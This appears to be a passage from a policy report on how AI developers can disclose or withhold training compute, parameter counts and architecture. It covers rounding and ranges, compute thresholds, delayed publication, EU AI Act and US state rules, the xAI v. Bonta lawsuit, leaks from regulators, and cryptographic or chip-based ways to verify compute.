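If a developer rounds both numbers to one significant figure, a rival could still tell that it had used far more data than the standard ratio of 20 would suggest, which is the main strategic fact. This holds in every row but the last. A developer that wants to hide this choice therefore needs to either give wide ranges for both numbers or publish the compute and withhold the parameter count.

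Rounding to one significant figure also protects developers unevenly. A published figure of 1 × 10²⁶ covers true values from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10²⁶, while 9 × 10²⁵ covers only 8.5 to 9.5 × 10²⁵. Fixed bands, such as 1 to 3 and 3 to 10 times a power of ten, would protect developers more equally. The EU's documentation form for developers uses ranges for some quantities.

A rival could also use a compute figure to compare efficiency, but a tenfold range hides a good deal. In the earlier example of two equally good models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both developers would report the range 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, so neither would discover the threefold difference. A range this wide would rarely improve on a well-funded laboratory's own estimate, unless that estimate straddled the edge of a range.

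The same range can be more useful to the public, which knows less than such a laboratory. Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute already differ by only a factor of about five, so a tenfold range would add little beyond official confirmation. It would add much more for the eight OpenAI and Google models that Epoch AI lists without any compute figure. Training compute has doubled about every six months in the deep learning era, so a tenfold range corresponds to about 20 months of growth. That is too coarse for comparing this year's models with last year's but good enough for following the trend over a decade.

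Reporting training compute as a range hides the exact figure only if the developer's other disclosures are equally vague. If Meta had reported Llama 4's compute as between 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but still published its GPU-hours, outsiders would have ignored the range and estimated compute from the GPU-hours.

### Saying that a model crossed a threshold

A developer can disclose that training its model took more than a given amount of compute without saying how much more. This gives outsiders a minimum but no maximum. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the minimum is about 8 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation, or $16 million at $2 per hour. The same disclosure would apply to a model that only just crossed the threshold and to Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates used 46 times the threshold.

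Disclosing only whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP reveals little about the leading developers, since everyone assumes their flagship models are above that threshold. It reveals more about a smaller company or an unusually efficient model. The public also learns which legal duties apply, and that may be all some people need to know.

Saying where a model falls relative to several compute thresholds can reveal a range for its training compute. As Casper and colleagues note, a US export framework from January 2025, which the government later abandoned, set a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that says its model is above 10²⁵ and below 10²⁶ FLOP has, intentionally or not, disclosed a tenfold range.

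Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold can also depend on what the developer counts. By the token formula, Scout took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Maverick about 2 × 10²⁴, so both are below the EU's threshold. If Meta included the compute used to train their teacher model, Behemoth, both would be well above it. A developer's statement about a threshold is therefore of little use unless it also says what was counted.

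### Publishing after a delay

A delay keeps a figure secret while it is most valuable and gives researchers the exact number later. How long the delay needs to be depends on how quickly models go out of date. The Decoder reported that, from February 2024 to mid-2026, the median leading model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index for only about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would probably change three or four times in six months.

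The seven-week figure is imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025 with a score of 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later with 147.1, but their 90% ranges overlap. Epoch AI also recalculates every score as new test results arrive, so a narrow change of lead can later disappear. The overall rate of improvement is clearer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that led six months ago would now be about 7 points behind, which is more than the difference between o1 and o3.

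Delaying disclosure by six months to a year would probably remove most of the competitive value of a compute total, though nobody has measured this. By then, a competitor has newer models of its own to learn from and is planning a run for which the old total is a poor guide.

However, a model's design can still be valuable after the model has lost its lead. Mistral used nearly the same layout as DeepSeek-V3 a year after DeepSeek published it, when newer models had long since overtaken DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek had waited 12 months to describe its architecture, the design would still have been worth copying. Developers also reuse designs, so a detailed account of last year's model may describe much of this year's. It therefore makes more sense to disclose an architecture once the developer has stopped using it than after a fixed period. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it asked researchers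 to keep the hidden widths of its newer models secret but not those of its retired ones.

Delayed disclosure affects some public uses more than others. It does little harm to historians of the field or to researchers who separate the effects of scale from those of better methods, because both work with past data. People who want to know a model's electricity use can also wait, but safety researchers sometimes can't. When they learned that GPT-6 Astra used a looped transformer, they wanted to find out, before other companies copied the technique, how much of the model's reasoning it hid. An answer a year later would have been too late.

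A plan to disclose later is also useful only if the developer keeps to it. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but withheld it for its next model in 2025, and nothing obliged it to publish. A developer that intends to publish later can commit to a date and specific figures when it releases the model, so that outsiders can check whether it follows through.

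## Telling regulators instead of the public

A developer can also give exact figures only to regulators or auditors who have to keep them secret, and give the public at most a summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for models that developers use inside their own companies. The paper proposes disclosing how much of a developer's computing goes to running such models, because a shift towards internal use may mean that AI is doing more of the research. It accepts that competitors could learn about the developer's strategy from this figure, or speed up their own work in response. Developers would therefore publish only a general summary, and would give anything too sensitive to summarise, such as GPU-hours, to regulators or to outside reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

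Telling regulators instead of the public would answer most of Google's objection to publishing, since competitors can't combine figures they don't receive. EU law already includes a version of this approach.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system with three audiences (regulators, business customers and the public), in which the most sensitive information goes to the fewest people.

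Regulators can get the most information. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the list of what developers must document, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute, training time, and known or estimated energy consumption. Developers don't have to send this to anyone until the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority requests it. The documentation duty applies to general-purpose models, including those well below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for extra obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10²³ FLOP is one sign that a model that generates language is general-purpose.

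Business customers that build the model into their own products get a shorter list. The European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the architecture and number of parameters but leaves out compute, training time and energy. The public gets only a summary of the training data, under *Article 53*.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and usage, and license it for anyone to use, modify and distribute. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An open-source model below that threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, could therefore qualify, and its developer would not have to document its compute for anyone.

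The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being listed suggests that a model crossed the threshold but doesn't prove it, because the Commission can add models for other reasons.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* gives the rules for officials who receive the documentation. They must protect trade secrets, request only what is strictly necessary, secure the information against intruders and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share it with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential. The protection has exceptions from EU trade secrets law, such as for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

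### What each recipient gets

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that specifies how precise each figure must be.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
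| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute to run a set task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

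With these figures, the AI Office could run the double check on compute that Erben and colleagues proposed.

The ranges hide less from national authorities than they seem to. Suppose a developer reports that its model needs 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so:

active parameters ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (2 × 100,000) = 200 billion

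If the developer also reports 8 × 10¹³ training tokens, the usual formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, even though the authority was supposed to learn only the order of magnitude. The energy figure would reveal nearly as much, as it does for Llama 4. The ranges would still help if only one item leaked, or if an authority requested only one or two.

Customers learn very little. The form's highest range for total parameters is "more than 1 trillion". Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are both well above that, so customers of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably get the same answer. Annex XII calls for the number of parameters, but Article 53 makes the duty to customers subject to the protection of trade secrets, which may explain why the form gives customers a range.

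### Who signed, and what enforcement adds

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the transparency chapter, which contains the form. Both companies must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that their alternative way of doing so is adequate.

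Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the Code scored slightly higher on the 2025 transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and scored zero on compute. This is consistent with the Code, which encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which include GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 but not GPT-5. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to supply what the AI Office requests by the office's deadline. Because these requests are between the AI Office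 and the developer, the public may not know when one is made or how the developer answers.

### American rules

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department adopted the rule.

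California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. They don't have to disclose how much compute they used, but they do need to know whether it was above the threshold. They may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

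A release report under SB 53 is therefore some evidence that the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The evidence is weak because a developer can publish the same kind of report for a model trained with less compute.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It has the same compute threshold and similar duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents.

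| Rule | Training compute | Size and architecture | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex XI | To regulators on request | To regulators on request | Nothing |
| EU, Annex XII | Not covered | To business customers | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reporting to the government above 10²⁶ | Not specifically covered | Nothing |
| California, SB 53 | Only decides who is covered | Not covered | Safety framework and release reports |
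| New York, RAISE Act | Only decides who is covered | Not covered | Safety framework |
| California, AB 2013 | Not covered | Not covered | Summary of training data |

None of these rules makes a model's training compute, parameter count or detailed architecture public.

### xAI's case against California

The best test so far of whether a developer can use secrecy to defeat an AI disclosure law involves California's training data law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their datasets. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources, whether the data are under copyright, and the number of data points, which a developer may give as a range.

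xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. In a later motion, described in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it said that the law gave competitors a "roadmap" to how it develops its models. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Under the Fifth, the government must pay compensation when it takes private property, and xAI argued that forcing it to publish a trade secret would be such a taking.

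In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he agreed that xAI had the right to sue but found its Fifth Amendment claim too abstract. xAI had to show that the particular information the law would make it publish was a trade secret.

The legal blog post *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the ruling on free speech at length. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, so the state would have to show that the law directly advanced a substantial public interest and went no further than necessary. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about the datasets. But he saw "a distinct possibility"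 that xAI would eventually win on this point, because there was little evidence yet about how useful the summaries were. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that he ruled only that xAI had not met the high standard for an emergency order. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

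Other developers have complied. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries, according to Julius Hattingh's commentary on the case. Supporters of the law, including Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to the ingredient list on a food label.

A developer that challenged a law requiring it to publish compute would have some advantages over xAI. A FLOP total is a single number that the company can identify and show it has kept secret, so a judge would be less likely to call the claim abstract. A law that demanded exact figures or a detailed architecture would also reveal more than AB 2013, which accepts general descriptions and ranges. And a state might find it harder to show how a consumer would use a FLOP total than how a hospital would use the fact that a model was trained on medical research. A court could still doubt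 that the total has much commercial value, particularly if the law let developers round it or wait six months to publish it.

Reporting to a regulator avoids much of this dispute, as long as the regulator keeps the information secret. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals data it had promised to keep confidential.

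The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in CK v Dun & Bradstreet, where a woman wanted to know how a company had assessed her credit. The court held that the company couldn't refuse simply by claiming trade secrecy, and that a court or authority had to examine the secret and weigh the two interests in each case. Margoni and King want the same procedure under the AI Act. The developer would have to justify its secrecy, an authority would decide and record its reasons, and a court could review the decision. This would also help when companies label basic facts about their systems proprietary, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns could undermine the Act's other transparency duties.

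But Margoni and King's argument is much stronger for training data than for compute. They stress that authors and others need information about the data to enforce their legal rights, but few people need a FLOP total for that. They also think trade secret law fits structured know-how better than large collections of public text, and a new architecture is a good example of structured know-how.

### Accounts and share offerings

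Investors also have a legal claim to information. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must publish audited accounts and explain its main costs, so an AI developer that did this would have to disclose something about its spending on compute. This would be more reliable evidence than press reports of a company's cloud bill. But accounts cover a whole company over a quarter or a year, and they don't have to divide the spending between training and serving customers, let alone among models.

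Suppliers' documents can also reveal a developer's commitments. When the cloud company CoreWeave went public in March 2025, it disclosed a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. An outsider could estimate how much computing power the contract would buy, but not what OpenAI would train with it.

### Leaks from regulators

Giving a figure to a regulator creates another copy that someone could steal, and regulators have lost valuable secrets before. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and used unpublished company results to trade shares. In 2020 intruders took documents about Covid-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency, and some of them appeared online the following month. An official could also memorise a model's main figures.

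The harm from a leak would depend on its timing. A leaked form about an old model would matter little, but a rival could learn from a leaked notice about a model still in training that a very large run was under way, months before the release. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that they will reach it. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should give notice when they commit resources to pre-training, which would be earlier still. Regulators have good reason to want early warning, but early notices would also be the most useful to a spy.

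The EU's rules reduce the risk by requiring officials to request information only when they need it and to delete it afterwards. A developer's own staff, cloud suppliers and former employees also know many of these figures, so telling a regulator adds to an existing risk, by an amount no one has measured.

### What the public loses

When only a regulator has the figures, everyone else has to trust it to check them. An understaffed agency might never ask for the documentation, or might accept a false number. Researchers outside government would also have no figures to work with. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers combine public disclosure with independent evaluations and whistleblower protections.

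A regulator could publish industry totals without naming companies, but this hides little when there are few companies. If it published the combined compute of three developers' largest runs, each developer could subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. Publishing the number of models in each tenfold range of compute would reveal less.

### Proving a figure without revealing it

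The simplest way to check a secret figure is to let an independent auditor see the records and publish only a conclusion, such as "below 10²⁶ FLOP". Developers could do this now. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic has already shared internal documents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so that METR could review a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but would no longer depend only on the developer's word.

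Cloud companies could also help verify how much compute a developer used. Erben and colleagues note that a provider can potentially do this without seeing the customer's proprietary information. The provider's rental records set an upper limit on the training run's compute. This doesn't work for Google or other developers that train in their own data centres.

Cryptography offers ways to rely less on trust. A developer could combine its compute figure with a long random number, apply a hash function, and publish the resulting code. A hash function is a standard formula that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. If the developer published the figure and the random number a year later, anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that the figure hadn't changed. The random number is necessary because a rival could otherwise find the figure by trying every possibility, since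 there are only 90 two-digit figures for each power of ten. Software everywhere uses hash functions, so a developer could do this today, but it wouldn't show that the original figure was accurate.

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a figure was below a threshold without revealing it. The cryptocurrency Monero uses such proofs to show that hidden payments are within an allowed range. The difficulty is connecting the figure to a real training run, because a developer could make up a figure and prove that it was below the threshold.

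*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) addresses this with a proof that the training was carried out as claimed. For an image model with 10 million parameters, generating the proof took about 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, a million steps would take more than 28 years. Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters, so the method is far from usable on a leading model.

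Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking training runs through the chips instead. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights it was training. Inspectors would collect these hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of a training run that matched them. The inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine. The scheme remains a research proposal, and it would require changes to the software built into the chips, a register of who owns them, and a secure place where inspectors could use the developer's records without copying them.

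A developer could prove beyond doubt that a declared run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still have runs it hadn't declared. Shavit's register of chips is meant to address this problem. Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers, since a very large run is hard to hide from the people who work on it.
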